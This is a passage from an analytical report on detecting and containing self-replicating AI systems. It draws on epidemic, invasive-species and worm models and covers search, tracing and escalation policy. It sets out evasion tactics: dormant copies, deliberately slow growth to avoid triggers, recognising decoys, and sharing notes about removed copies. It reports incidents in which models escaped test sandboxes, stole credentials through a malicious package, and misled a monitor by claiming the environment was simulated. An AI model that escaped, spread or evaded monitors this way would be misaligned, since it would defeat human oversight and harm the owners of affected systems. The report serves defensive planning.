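For an AI system, the equivalent of a symptom is the first sign that defenders would act on, and θ is the share of new copies made before that sign appears. If a system would make four copies when left alone, defenders relying on isolation must notice and disconnect it before it makes one. Fraser and colleagues count delays in the same way, so leaving a warning unread for six hours raises θ just as a better disguise would. A more sensitive detector may achieve little if the team doesn't act on its alerts until the next morning.

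Isolation also has to reach enough of the visible cases. If it works for a fraction ε of them, the reproduction number falls to R(1 − ε + εθ), where θ is the share of copying that happens before the first symptom. With R = 4 and ε = 75%, this comes to 1 + 3θ. Defenders who disconnect three out of every four copies they see might reasonably think they were containing the system, but the population would hold steady if θ were zero and grow otherwise.

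In Fraser and colleagues' model, contact tracing can cut transmission by a further factor of up to four if isolation is more than 90% effective. It helps less when each generation of infection is short, because contacts have already infected others by the time anyone reaches them. Tracing could be much faster for computers than for people because computers keep records of their connections, as long as defenders don't rely on records from infected hosts.

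Fraser and colleagues point out that health workers can estimate R and θ from the first few hundred infections if they trace contacts carefully. At a 40-minute doubling time, an AI system would go from one copy to several hundred in about six hours. It would be better to measure how early the warning signs appear in exercises on an isolated network than to wait for data from an incident.

### Thresholds below which populations collapse

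In the model so far, defenders have to keep removing copies until the last one is gone. Ecologists have found that many invading species are easier to eradicate because each individual does worse when few others are around, a pattern known as the Allee effect after the ecologist Warder Allee. If the effect is strong enough, deaths exceed births once the population falls below a threshold, and the population then keeps shrinking without further removals.

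*Population Ecology of Insect Invasions and Their Management* (Liebhold and Tobin, 2008) lists several reasons why small insect populations can fail. Insects may not find mates when they are rare, or may suffer from inbreeding. The European spruce bark beetle needs large numbers of adults to overwhelm a living tree's defences. Port inspectors in the United States intercepted it 286 times between 1985 and 2001, yet it had never established itself in North America, despite plenty of suitable trees.

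Managers can either push the population below the threshold or raise the threshold above the population, for example by releasing sterile insects so that fertile ones have more trouble finding each other. Neither requires killing every individual. The standard spray against the gypsy moth kills at most 95% of the insects, but one or two applications have often been enough to eradicate a sparse population. *The Allee effect, stochastic dynamics and the eradication of alien species* (Liebhold and Bascompte, 2003) found, in a model fitted to historical data, that killing a little over 80% of the moths was enough to eradicate small, isolated populations.

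AI copies don't need mates, so they lack the most common cause of an Allee effect, in which individuals do worse when their population is small. Cooperation could still produce one. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) argues that collaboration between agents creates a population threshold for takeoff. The clearest case is a model split across 15 cheap devices, since an agent that controls only 14 can't run it. The Toronto worm's copies also shared the passwords they found, so each copy probably did somewhat better when there were many others.

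Dependence on a few GPU hosts creates a bottleneck but not an Allee threshold. In the Toronto design, most copies had no model of their own and sent their requests to machines with GPUs. One working GPU host can keep the population going, and when there are fewer copies, each gets more of the host's time. Growth per copy should therefore rise as the population shrinks, which is the opposite of an Allee effect.

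A system is more likely to die out if its copies depend on a few GPU hosts. Suppose 20 copies depend on two GPU hosts, which have a reproduction number of 2, counting only new GPU hosts. The chance that the system dies out is 25%, compared with about one in a million for 20 independent copies with the same reproduction number. Defenders who have to choose which machines to disconnect first should therefore count GPU hosts separately. They can also block the dependent copies from reaching any model that could serve them.

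A leftover copy's harness can stay on a disk for years without a model and resume if it ever gets access to one, whereas a moth that can't find a mate dies within weeks. Reducing the number of copies below a threshold might therefore stop an AI system from spreading but not eradicate it.

Defenders' limits can create a more conventional Allee effect. Liebhold and Tobin mention that some species survive by being too numerous for their predators to eat, which protects large populations but leaves small ones exposed. Suppose a security team can clean 50 hosts a day, whatever the size of the outbreak. If copies double every 1.6 days, the team can shrink a population of up to about 115 copies but will lose ground against a larger one. If they double every 40 minutes, the limit is two copies. Extra staff from other organisations would raise the limit, though probably not fast enough in the second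 case. These limits hold only if the team can find 50 copies a day, which becomes less likely as copies get rarer.

### When the rates are the opponent's choice

The analysis so far treats b and d as properties of the system that can be measured as they would be for a virus. Viruses do change, and Thompson and colleagues cite the surge of COVID-19 in Britain after the more transmissible Alpha variant emerged. But an adaptive opponent could change its copying rate in response to detecting that someone was looking for it.

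A self-replicating AI system might well choose a lower growth rate. Suppose a fast system makes one copy a day and defenders remove half of its copies each day. Its reproduction number is 2 and it doubles every 1.4 days. A cautious version makes a copy only every ten days, but it is harder to detect, so defenders find and remove just 2.5% of its copies each day. Its reproduction number is 4, and an outbreak that starts from a single copy is half as likely to die out, yet it takes more than nine days to double. A trigger that responds only to rapid growth would catch the first system and miss the second, which is harder to eradicate.

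Copies can also stop replicating for a while. CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw as Code Red, stayed dormant for a day on each new host before it began to spread. Investigators who checked the records from around the time a machine started behaving strangely found nothing unusual, because the machine had been infected the day before. After Slammer, Moore and colleagues warned that a more sophisticated worm might go dormant once it had infected every susceptible machine, leaving tens of thousands of copies to do harm later. The number of active copies would fall just as steeply if they went dormant as it would if defenders removed them.

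Some diseases also have a dormant stage. The malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* can hide in the liver and cause a relapse long after the first illness. *Superinfection and the hypnozoite reservoir for Plasmodium vivax* includes these dormant parasites when it calculates the chance that the disease dies out. Defenders could extend the two-rate model in the same way, with separate counts for running and dormant copies. But the malaria model can use an average waking rate for the parasites. An agent could set its copies to wake on a particular date, or when news reports announced that the emergency was over, and defenders could not estimate that timing from past observations.

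The model can also be too pessimistic. It assumes that copies disappear one at a time and independently, which is wrong for a system that a company can stop by withdrawing the AI model it runs on.

*Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) points out that a steady flow of new escapes can sustain a population even when every existing line of copies is dying out. If *a* new copies escape each day, and the daily removal rate per copy, *d*, is higher than the copying rate, *b*, the population levels off at an average of *a*/(*d* − *b*) copies. With one escape a day, a removal rate of 0.6 and a copying rate of 0.5, the average is ten copies.

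Insects reinvade too, but Liebhold and Tobin don't consider this a reason to give up on eradication. Authorities have repeatedly eradicated the gypsy moth and the Mediterranean fruit fly from the same areas, because each campaign costs far less than letting the insects settle. Where elimination isn't feasible, a more modest goal may be enough. Thompson and colleagues cite Britain's response to mpox in 2022–2023, when the government judged local elimination impossible in the time available and aimed to keep the reproduction number below one. For an AI system, defenders would have to determine whether each new copy came from one they missed or from a new release, since better searching would help find missed copies but wouldn't prevent new releases.

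## Finding the copies

Defenders can only remove copies they have found, so the removal rate depends partly on how well they search. Nobody can inspect every computer all the time, so any search is a form of sampling. Its chance of success depends on how many copies exist, how much of the network defenders examine, and how often they recognise a copy when they inspect a computer that holds one.

### The chance of finding a population

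Epanchin-Niell, Brockerhoff and colleagues (2013), in *Designing cost-efficient surveillance strategies for early detection of invasive species*, put these quantities into a formula for insect traps. Let d be the number of traps per square kilometre, a the area the insects occupy, and y the chance that a trap inside that area catches one and somebody identifies it. If the traps stand at random, the chance of finding the population in one round is

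1 − exp(−d · a · y)

If trappers set one trap per square kilometre, and each trap within a population's area has a 60% chance of detecting it, they have a 26% chance of finding a population that covers half a square kilometre. The chance rises to 95% if the population covers five square kilometres.

For AI systems, the number of copies replaces the area. If defenders inspect a random 5% of hosts each day and recognise 60% of the copies they come across, each copy has a 3% chance of being found that day. The chance of finding at least one copy that day is 3% if there is one, 26% if there are ten, and 95% if there are a hundred.

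The population also grows during the search. Let r be its daily growth rate and h the daily chance of discovering any one copy. With N copies, the chance of discovery is about hN per day, and adding this up as the population grows from one copy gives h(N − 1)/r. The probability that nobody has found anything by the time there are N copies is therefore exp(−h(N − 1)/r), and the average size at first discovery is

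1 + r/h

With h at 3%, a system that doubles every 1.6 days has about 15 copies when defenders find the first one, and a system that doubles every 40 minutes has more than 800. A system that doubles only every nine days, but whose copies are ten times harder to recognise, has about 27 copies at discovery, after roughly six weeks. So a slower system can be larger at discovery than a faster one if its copies are harder to recognise.

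### How much searching is worth paying for

Epanchin-Niell and colleagues used their formula to calculate how many traps New Zealand should set around four ports for wood-boring beetles that arrive with imported goods. Without traps, the expected cost of future invasions was $776 million. The best programme would use just over 10,000 traps a year for 30 years and reduce the total to $476 million, including $54 million for trapping. A thousand well-placed traps would achieve about three quarters of that saving.

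Most of the benefit comes from finding populations while eradication is still worth attempting. With few traps, managers in the model spend little on eradication because they usually find the beetles too late. The inputs are partly guesses, but trapping paid for itself under every set of assumptions in the study. Nobody has comparable figures for the damage from AI systems or the cost of a missed copy. The general result probably still applies, though, and it favours starting with a modest search in the riskiest places over waiting for the money to search everywhere.

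The best amount of trapping also depends on how fast the pest spreads. *Approaches for estimating benefits and costs of interventions in plant biosecurity* explains that detecting slow populations can wait and that very fast ones soon run into a trap, so the populations in between may need the most traps. A software system that doubles every 40 minutes would also run into a sensor soon, but it might have hundreds of copies by then.

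Official plans for trapping insect pests can be surprisingly poor at detecting outbreaks. Stutts, Caton and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impacts of trap and lure costs and attractiveness*, simulated the standard American grid for the Mexican fruit fly, which has 760 traps over 25 square miles. The grid had only a 23% chance of a capture within 30 days, even though every simulated outbreak began in the central square mile, where the traps are densest. There is no agreed minimum for this probability, but *Simulation-based evaluation of two insect trapping grids for delimitation surveys* suggests 50%. It also notes that transport and maintenance make up about 90% of the cost of a trapping survey. Software sensors have a similar problem because they are cheap to install, but somebody has to investigate the alarms.

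### The hornet search in Washington State

The northern giant hornet, an Asian species that can destroy a honey bee colony in hours, reached Washington State in 2019. A homeowner found a large dead insect on the doormat and posted about it on Reddit, where other users recommended contacting the Washington Invasive Species Council. The council passed the report to entomologists at the Washington State Department of Agriculture (WSDA).

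In 2020, WSDA, other agencies and volunteers put out 1,681 traps baited with orange juice and rice wine. Looney, Carman and colleagues (2023), in *Detection and description of four Vespa mandarinia (Hymenoptera, Vespidae) nests*, report that the traps caught 15 hornets that year. Finding them required sorting more than 18,000 trap collections, or about 1,200 for each hornet. People caught two more hornets in nets, and another 17 confirmed reports came from photographs or dead specimens.

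An empty trap is weak evidence that there are no hornets. Salp (2022) argues in *With hornet trapping, finding nothing means something* that the traps work, because five of them caught two giant hornets in about two weeks in a part of South Korea where the species is well established. But at least three of those five traps must have caught none. In Washington, none of the traps around a nest that the state destroyed had caught a giant hornet, according to Northwest Public Broadcasting (2021).

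WSDA also tested its own trappers. Once a week in 2021, staff hid a preserved hornet in a random trap in each trapper's area to see whether the trapper would report it. Network defenders could do the same with harmless test copies to measure y, at least for copies that resemble the test ones.

Trapping workers doesn't kill a nest, so the team used catches and sightings to decide where to capture live hornets. They radio-tagged these and tried to follow them back to the nest. The first tagged hornet would not fly, and the second flew out of range within an hour. A later one led them 240 metres to the nest, more than three weeks after the first live capture. By then the nest held 76 queens, and another 25 emerged while the researchers were studying it. If the search had taken a few weeks longer, the queens might already have left to start other nests.

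The team found three more nests in 2021, and WSDA says that public reports led to all four, directly or indirectly. This is encouraging for defenders who depend on tips from outsiders, but a copy on somebody's computer is much harder to notice than a giant hornet, which is up to 44 millimetres long and had been widely covered in the news.

### Telescopes, decoys and sinkholes

A network telescope is a large block of internet addresses that no computer uses. Nobody has a good reason to contact these addresses, so traffic that arrives there often comes from a program trying addresses at random. Moore, Shannon and Brown counted many of the computers infected by the Code Red worm with a telescope in San Diego that covered about one in 256 of all addresses. An infected computer that tries ten random addresses a second hits a telescope of that size every 26 seconds on average. The same computer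 would take nearly two hours on average to hit a telescope of 65,536 addresses.

Telescopes are much less useful against a program that chooses its targets. CodeRedII already sent only about one probe in eight to completely random addresses and mostly probed nearby networks. An AI agent may never contact an unused address. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an unreleased model that reached the internet by mistake during a test scanned roughly 9,000 targets. If it had picked them at random, the San Diego telescope would have received about 35 of its probes. But the model was looking for a way to complete its task, so the real number could easily have been zero.

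Decoy machines, or honeypots, look like ordinary computers but have no real users, so any login is suspicious. Defenders can also leave decoy passwords on real machines. Guan and colleagues report that the worm in the Toronto experiment systematically reused passwords it had found, so decoy passwords should work well against a similar worm. They also list regular contact over unusual network ports and the worm's own login keys on each host as signs of infection. But they warn that a worm built to hide could clean up the logs or imitate normal traffic.

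An agent might also recognise a decoy. The unreleased Anthropic model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. Current models may therefore be poor at telling real systems from fake ones, but they do check, and defenders shouldn't count on them to keep getting it wrong.

A decoy can also endanger its owner. In another of the Anthropic incidents, Claude published a malicious package, and a security company's scanner automatically installed it to check it. The package's code ran on the scanner and stole credentials that gave Claude access to more of the company's systems.

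Many malicious programs contact a fixed address for instructions. In a sinkhole, defenders take over that address so that infected machines contact them instead. In 2017 the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address that the WannaCry worm was checking. This revealed infected computers and stopped most of the spread, because the worm was written to halt if it got a response from the address.

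Counting machines by their internet addresses gives only a rough estimate. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took over the Torpig network of infected computers for ten days in 2009 and saw about 1.2 million addresses. These belonged to only about 180,000 machines, because a computer's address can change from day to day. Counting addresses can also produce an underestimate, because a whole office may share one address.

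A self-replicating AI system that carries its own weights may not need a command address. But if most of its copies depend on a few GPU hosts, as in the Toronto design, each host can serve as a sinkhole. Defenders who find such a host could get a list of the copies that use it by recording its incoming traffic on network equipment before disconnecting it.

### Tracing from one copy to the next

Defenders can make the search much less random by contact tracing, using login, account and payment records that the AI copies couldn't alter. A password stored on one host and then used on another suggests a route between them. The same login key on several hosts links them even if nobody knows which came first. Cloud accounts may share a payment card, phone number or recovery email, and a payment can connect accounts at otherwise unrelated companies.

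Defenders can often find more copies by tracing a copy back to its parent than by tracing forward to its descendants. Suppose again that one copy in ten makes twenty new copies and the rest make none. Defenders who pick a copy and look for its descendants will usually find nothing. If they look for its parent, they find a copy that made twenty, and the parent's records can lead them to the other nineteen. The parent may have disappeared by then, but login records held elsewhere may remain.

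Defenders can also watch a live copy to find others, much as WSDA followed its tagged hornets, but the population keeps growing while they watch. If it doubles every 1.6 days, it grows by about half in a day, which may be acceptable if watching reveals a dozen other hosts. If it doubles every 40 minutes, even an hour of watching lets it nearly triple. Defenders could block the copy from spreading while they watch, but it may detect the block and stop contacting the other copies.

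Tracing can falsely link a clean machine to an infected one, because employees share passwords and thousands of unrelated customers can use the same cloud service. If investigators treat every connection as evidence of infection, they'll soon have more suspected machines than they can check. A sensible rule might require two independent links, such as a shared key and a matching file transfer, before anyone disconnects a machine based on tracing alone.

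### Who holds the signals

A replicating AI system gives off plenty of signals, but they end up with different organisations.

| Signal | Who can see it | Why they may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy GPU use | Machine's owner or cloud provider | Ordinary AI work looks similar |
| Transfer of weights | Network operators and sites that host models | Many people download the same files |
| Calls to a commercial model | The company that runs the model | Calls may come from many stolen accounts |
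| New cloud accounts or rented GPUs | Cloud providers | Copies may use several providers |
| Payments | Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges | Amounts may be small, and hijacked machines cost nothing |
| Reused passwords and login keys | Each organisation that keeps login records | A valid password looks like a normal login |

The company that runs a commercial model can probably see the most, because it can read the agent's requests and the model's answers. A cloud provider may know that a customer's GPUs are busy all night but not what they are running.

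The malicious package shows how scattered the evidence can be. Anthropic reports that before Claude published the package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, it tried to use credentials for online payment companies, looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, and opened an account with a free email provider. Each of these services could have seen at most a small, slightly odd request. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it.

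When somebody runs an open-weight model on a private machine without renting hardware, no outside company receives any of these signals. The machine's owner could notice, and so could the network operator if the machine sent out unusual traffic. Somani and colleagues identify this as a gap, since people can use and modify such models with little oversight. They also found that detection depends on pre-release tests and monitoring by developers, with little independent checking. They found no consensus on the best warning signs. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use.

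One recommendation is that governments keep better track of computing resources. This would help most against a system that rents large numbers of GPUs, as in METR's scenario. It would do little against one running on hijacked computers, whose owners bought them for ordinary reasons, and almost nothing against a model split across cheap TV boxes.

Sharing information would probably help in more cases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* rates isolated incidents as warning level 2 and a consistent pattern across different deployments as level 3. A company that sees only its own systems can't tell these two levels apart. Somebody has to compare reports from several companies, and the companies have to be willing to send them.

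### Anthropic's search of its own records

The best-measured example of an imperfect search is Anthropic's review of its own cybersecurity tests. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its tests for similar cases. None of the cases it found involved self-replication, but searching for copies involves much the same difficulty of finding a few bad runs among a great many harmless ones.

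Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified three incidents by the next day. In each, Claude had gained access to a real organisation's systems after being told that it was in a simulation without internet access. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

In August, while gathering records for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

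The quick search found three of the four known incidents. It missed the fourth because it didn't cover that set of transcripts, not because a reviewer misread them. In the trap formula, this corresponds to an area with no traps, where making the traps more sensitive has no effect. A defender who believes they have searched everything should probably check how the list of places to search was compiled before spending money on a better detector.

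The wider search shows how hard rare events are to find. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts. If the review of the 9.2 million had wrongly flagged one in a thousand, people would have had to sort through 9,200 false alarms.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the original three incidents, much as WSDA tested its trappers with planted hornets. The classifiers that look for cyberattacks would have blocked all three. But a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of the actions in the malicious package incident, because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. The monitor would probably have missed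 the unreleased model's incident if the model hadn't itself mentioned the harm.

The conditions for this search were favourable. Anthropic had complete records, including the models' reasoning, and found no attempt to conceal evidence. Defenders looking for copies on other people's computers will have far less information, so a quick first pass will probably find fewer than three out of four.

### When copies avoid the search

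Once defenders have found some copies, they can estimate how many there are in total with a method biologists often use for animal populations. They search twice and count how many copies turn up both times. Suppose one search finds 40 copies, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first search found 12 of the second search's 30, or 40%, so its 40 copies should be about 40% of the total, which gives an estimate of 100. In general, if the searches find A and B copies, with C in common, the estimate is A × B/C.

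Estimating the total number of copies from the overlap between two searches works only if the searches are independent and all copies are equally easy to find. Suppose there are 100 noisy copies and 100 quiet ones, and each search has a 50% chance of finding each noisy copy and a 5% chance of finding each quiet one. Each search finds about 55 copies, and about 25 are on both lists, which gives an estimate of about 120 when the real number is 200. The overlap is large only because both searches tend to find the same noisy copies, but it makes the defenders more confident in the estimate.

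Anthropic's two searches found three and four incidents, with three in common, so the formula gives a total of four. This is weak evidence that there were no others, because both searches used AI to look for similar signs of internet access and could both have missed an incident that left different signs.

Agents can make the bias worse. An animal that has escaped a trap may avoid the next one, but it can't warn the rest of its species. In Anthropic's experiments with small models, later copies read notes from earlier ones and got better at their task. If copies share notes about which of them disappeared and what those copies were doing at the time, each copy the defenders remove could make the rest harder to find. The defenders would then find fewer new copies, just as they would if few were left.

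Defenders can reduce the problem by combining searches that are likely to fail for different reasons, such as one based on login records and one based on power use. A copy that logs in with valid passwords still uses electricity when it runs. The estimate still leaves out any copy that neither search could find, such as one stored on an unplugged disk.

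## Deciding when to escalate and who may order it

Two or three copies of an AI system on a company's network may justify disconnecting a few machines, but they wouldn't justify cutting off a country's internet. As the copies multiply, harsher measures can become worth the disruption they cause, and someone with the authority to order them has to judge when they are.

### Gruetzemacher's classes

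Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework first separates cases where people could regain control from cases where they couldn't. If they couldn't, no response plan would help, and the only useful work is done beforehand, such as fitting power stations with shutdown switches that no software can override. If regaining control is possible but extremely costly, the response depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial. It is adversarial if a system deliberately undermines human control, and accidental if no system is working against people, as might happen when many agents compete for energy or money faster than anyone can step in.

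Circuit breakers are for accidents, and escalatory measures are for adversaries. Escalatory measures stay in force until defenders have verified that the threat is gone. Each type has three classes of severity.

| Class | Circuit breakers (accidental) | Escalatory measures (adversarial) |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant limits on infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human approval at checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, deploying defensive AI |
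| 1: significant limits | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency control of computing power | Splitting or shutting down networks, cutting off computing power, a coordinated international response |
| 2: widespread shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, disconnecting infrastructure across borders | Shutting down power and production, even at catastrophic cost, to prevent something worse |

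Class 0 covers measures up to the scale of a single data centre. Gruetzemacher expects escalation to jump abruptly from there to Class 1, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to have stopped at two or three. Class 2 measures could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, so they require very high confidence and approval at the highest political level. Automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would itself cause a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher allows a possible exception if people can no longer carry out containment.

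Two of the framework's adversarial scenarios involve self-replicating systems. In the first, a capable system has just escaped and still depends on a few machines that defenders can identify. Speed matters most here. In the second, a swarm of less capable agents has spread across cloud servers and household devices, and containing it would probably take a long campaign.

The classes don't suit a swarm well. Copies on TV boxes in twenty homes might do almost no damage, which suggests Class 0, but they have already spread far beyond a single facility. Gruetzemacher concedes that Class 1 measures could miss a system on consumer devices, because those measures act on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. A policy for replicating systems probably needs an extra step that takes little effort but reaches many networks, such as asking every internet provider to block one address.

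Gruetzemacher proposes moving up a class once the incident has done roughly as much damage as the new measures would do. This threshold keeps the response in proportion, but it has a serious weakness when the damage is growing quickly.

Gruetzemacher acknowledges other limits. The boundaries between classes are vague, and the framework barely covers cooperation between states, which would be needed to contain any system spread across borders. It also leaves out detection and verification, so it doesn't explain how responders would tell an accident from an adversary. That is a large omission, because responders must make that distinction to choose between the table's two columns.

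### The RAND and Apollo plans

Somani and colleagues at RAND focus on the organisations that would have to respond. They want developers to write clear escalation protocols and practise them regularly. OpenAI has since introduced a new protocol. They also recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting, set up channels for developers' employees to disclose problems, and protect whistleblowers. Employees could use such a channel to prompt a response when a manager would rather wait. Somani and colleagues found that emergency thresholds were missing, but their plan doesn't supply them.

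*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, distinguishes three degrees of incident. A "deviation" does some harm but is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. The threshold between a deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion in economic damage. Stix and colleagues based this figure on a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation.

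These categories come from a review of 130 works that found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Eight of these were bounded, and the other four ended in extinction.

The playbook is meant to measure both how severe an incident is and how hard it is to stop, but Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for both, even though the two could easily differ for a self-replicating system. A quiet population of copies might cost very little and still be almost impossible to remove, and a purely financial threshold would class it as a deviation. Stix and colleagues list such cases as a subject for future research. Most of their practical advice is about preventing incidents by limiting where companies use an AI system, which tools it has and what it may do with them. They call for emergency response plans that are easy to put into effect but don't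 develop one.

The Institute for Security and Technology bases escalation on warning signs instead of damage. It proposes seven indicators, including scheming, deception and the manipulation of vulnerable users, and wants organisations to agree on their responses before an indicator reaches a critical level. These signs could appear before any damage does, but they are harder to measure than financial losses. That leaves open how sure responders should be before they act.

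### When a measure is worth its cost

Suppose officials receive a report that copies are spreading, and they think there is a 5% chance that it is true. If it is, they expect the copies to cause $50 billion in damage. A partial network shutdown would prevent 60% of that damage, but it would cost $1 billion whether or not the report is true. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, L the future loss if nobody acts, s the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and C its cost. Acting is better than doing nothing if

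p × L × s > C

The shutdown's expected benefit is 5% × $50 billion × 60%, or $1.5 billion, which exceeds its $1 billion cost. Unless the officials have a better option, they should order the shutdown even though the report is probably false. The break-even probability is C/(L × s), or about 3.3%.

L covers only future damage, since no measure can undo what has already happened. Gruetzemacher's threshold is based on past damage, which is a poor guide while the number of copies is growing. If total damage is proportional to the number of copies, and that number doubles every 1.6 days, as estimated for the Toronto worm, damage would take nearly 11 days to grow from $10 million to $1 billion. Officials who waited for it to match the cost of a $1 billion shutdown would miss the chance to reduce it during those days. If the number of copies doubled every 40 minutes, the same growth would take about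 four and a half hours.

The formula also shows why a policy should have several steps. Suppose blocking one model's traffic costs $10 million and prevents 20% of the damage. That is worth doing if the chance of a real threat is above 0.1%, so officials could do it on a weak report. Once the block is in place, they should count only the additional damage a shutdown would prevent. If the two measures together prevent 60%, the shutdown adds 40 percentage points. If the chance of a real threat is 5%, that addition is worth $1 billion, which only equals the cost of the shutdown.

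These inputs are all guesses, and a modest error can reverse the answer. The formula is least useful for the gravest decisions because, if L is human extinction, almost any probability seems to justify almost any measure, including a power cut that would kill many people. Gruetzemacher's demand for very high confidence looks like a better safeguard for such decisions than a calculation based on guesses.

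### Fast growth and false alarms

Officials can usually investigate before they decide. Suppose that in 12 hours they could find out for certain whether the report was true. Waiting would avoid an unnecessary shutdown if the report was false, but if it was true, the shutdown would come later and prevent less harm.

Let s₀ be the share of damage that the shutdown prevents if it starts now, and s₁ the share if it starts after the investigation. The expected gain from acting now is pLs₀ − C. The expected gain from waiting is p(Ls₁ − C), because officials then pay for the shutdown only if the threat is real. As long as the shutdown would still be worthwhile after the wait, acting now is better if

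p > C/(C + L(s₀ − s₁))

The table applies this to the same shutdown at two speeds of growth. The shares prevented after 12 hours are illustrative.

| | Doubling every 1.6 days | Doubling every 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Share prevented by acting now | 60% | 60% |
| Share prevented after 12 hours | 58% | 5% |
| Expected gain from acting now, if p is 5% | $500 million | $500 million |
| Expected gain from waiting, if p is 5% | $1.4 billion | $75 million |
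| Probability above which to act now | 50% | 3.5% |

Officials should investigate the slow system before acting unless they already think the threat is more likely real than not, but they should act against the fast one even if the chance of a real threat is only 5%. In practice, an investigation would seldom give a certain answer, so waiting is somewhat less valuable than the table suggests.

False alarms weaken the case for a shutdown. If one in 20 alarms is real, an alarm on its own means a 5% chance of a real threat. If one in 100 is real, the chance is 1%, and the expected benefit of the shutdown falls to $300 million. Shutting down after all 100 alarms would cost $100 billion to prevent $30 billion in damage. Owners who had been through dozens of needless shutdowns might also stop complying.

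A second check can make a trigger usable even if it raises many false alarms. If the second check confirms 90% of real incidents and only 10% of false alarms, and its errors are independent of the first check's, an alarm that passes both has about an 8% chance of being real, which is enough to justify the shutdown. However, the second check would have to be quick, and neither check would catch copies that deliberately stayed below the trigger.

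### How the WHO raises the alarm

The World Health Organization (WHO) faces the same problem with outbreaks, and its rules separate notification from the declaration of an emergency. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the WHO of even a single case of certain diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new types of human influenza. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar rule for AI, with immediate escalation if a model's weights leak or its developer loses control of it, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The paper argues for acting before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the damage. A self-replicating system could easily meet all three conditions.

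Declaring an emergency is a separate decision, which the WHO's director-general makes after hearing from a committee of experts. For years there was only one level of emergency, a "public health emergency of international concern". Critics have often said these declarations came too late. In 2014 the WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa more than four months after it first reported the outbreak in Guinea. In January 2020 its committee was divided over COVID-19, and the director-general declared an emergency a week later, on 30 January. An independent panel concluded that the WHO could have declared it by 22 January, and that too many countries then did little during February.

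Having only two options, declaring an emergency or not, probably made the committee's decision harder. In January 2020, its members asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. When countries amended the regulations in 2024, they instead added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". This is an international emergency in which a disease is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause substantial social and economic disruption. The amendments came into force in September 2025, though the United States rejected them.

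The new level may help mobilise governments in a severe crisis, but it doesn't stop committees from hesitating at the start. For AI, it would be more useful to add a low level that doesn't commit anyone to a shutdown. Officials could declare it on weak evidence to make companies search their systems and preserve records, and could withdraw it without much embarrassment if the report turned out to be false.

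### Deciding without knowing who is responsible

RAND has tested how senior officials might handle such a decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, with 50 participants in total. The participants, who included current and former US officials as well as researchers, played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the president. Each run lasted two hours and had two turns.

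In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people had died in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible, and the players' preferred responses depended on whom they suspected.

If China was behind the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, particularly around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that might include China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they thought they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks and stop the spread. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

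The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In every run, they also considered a widespread shutdown of connected machines but doubted that the government could carry it out. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to switch off only those.

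In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. In all four runs, the players wanted to strike back at the agents and to work with other countries, including China. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications needed for such a response. Players also wanted to know more about the agents' motives, since the agents had made no contact.

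Once the players knew that AI agents were responsible, they knew whether to treat China as an enemy or a partner, but not how to stop the agents. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. The exercise can't show whether the measures from the first turn would have worked, because every group got the same bad news in the second turn. It does suggest that a policy should permit some containment before anyone has established who is responsible. At the Toronto worm's estimated speed, a population could grow about 20-fold in the week the players waited.

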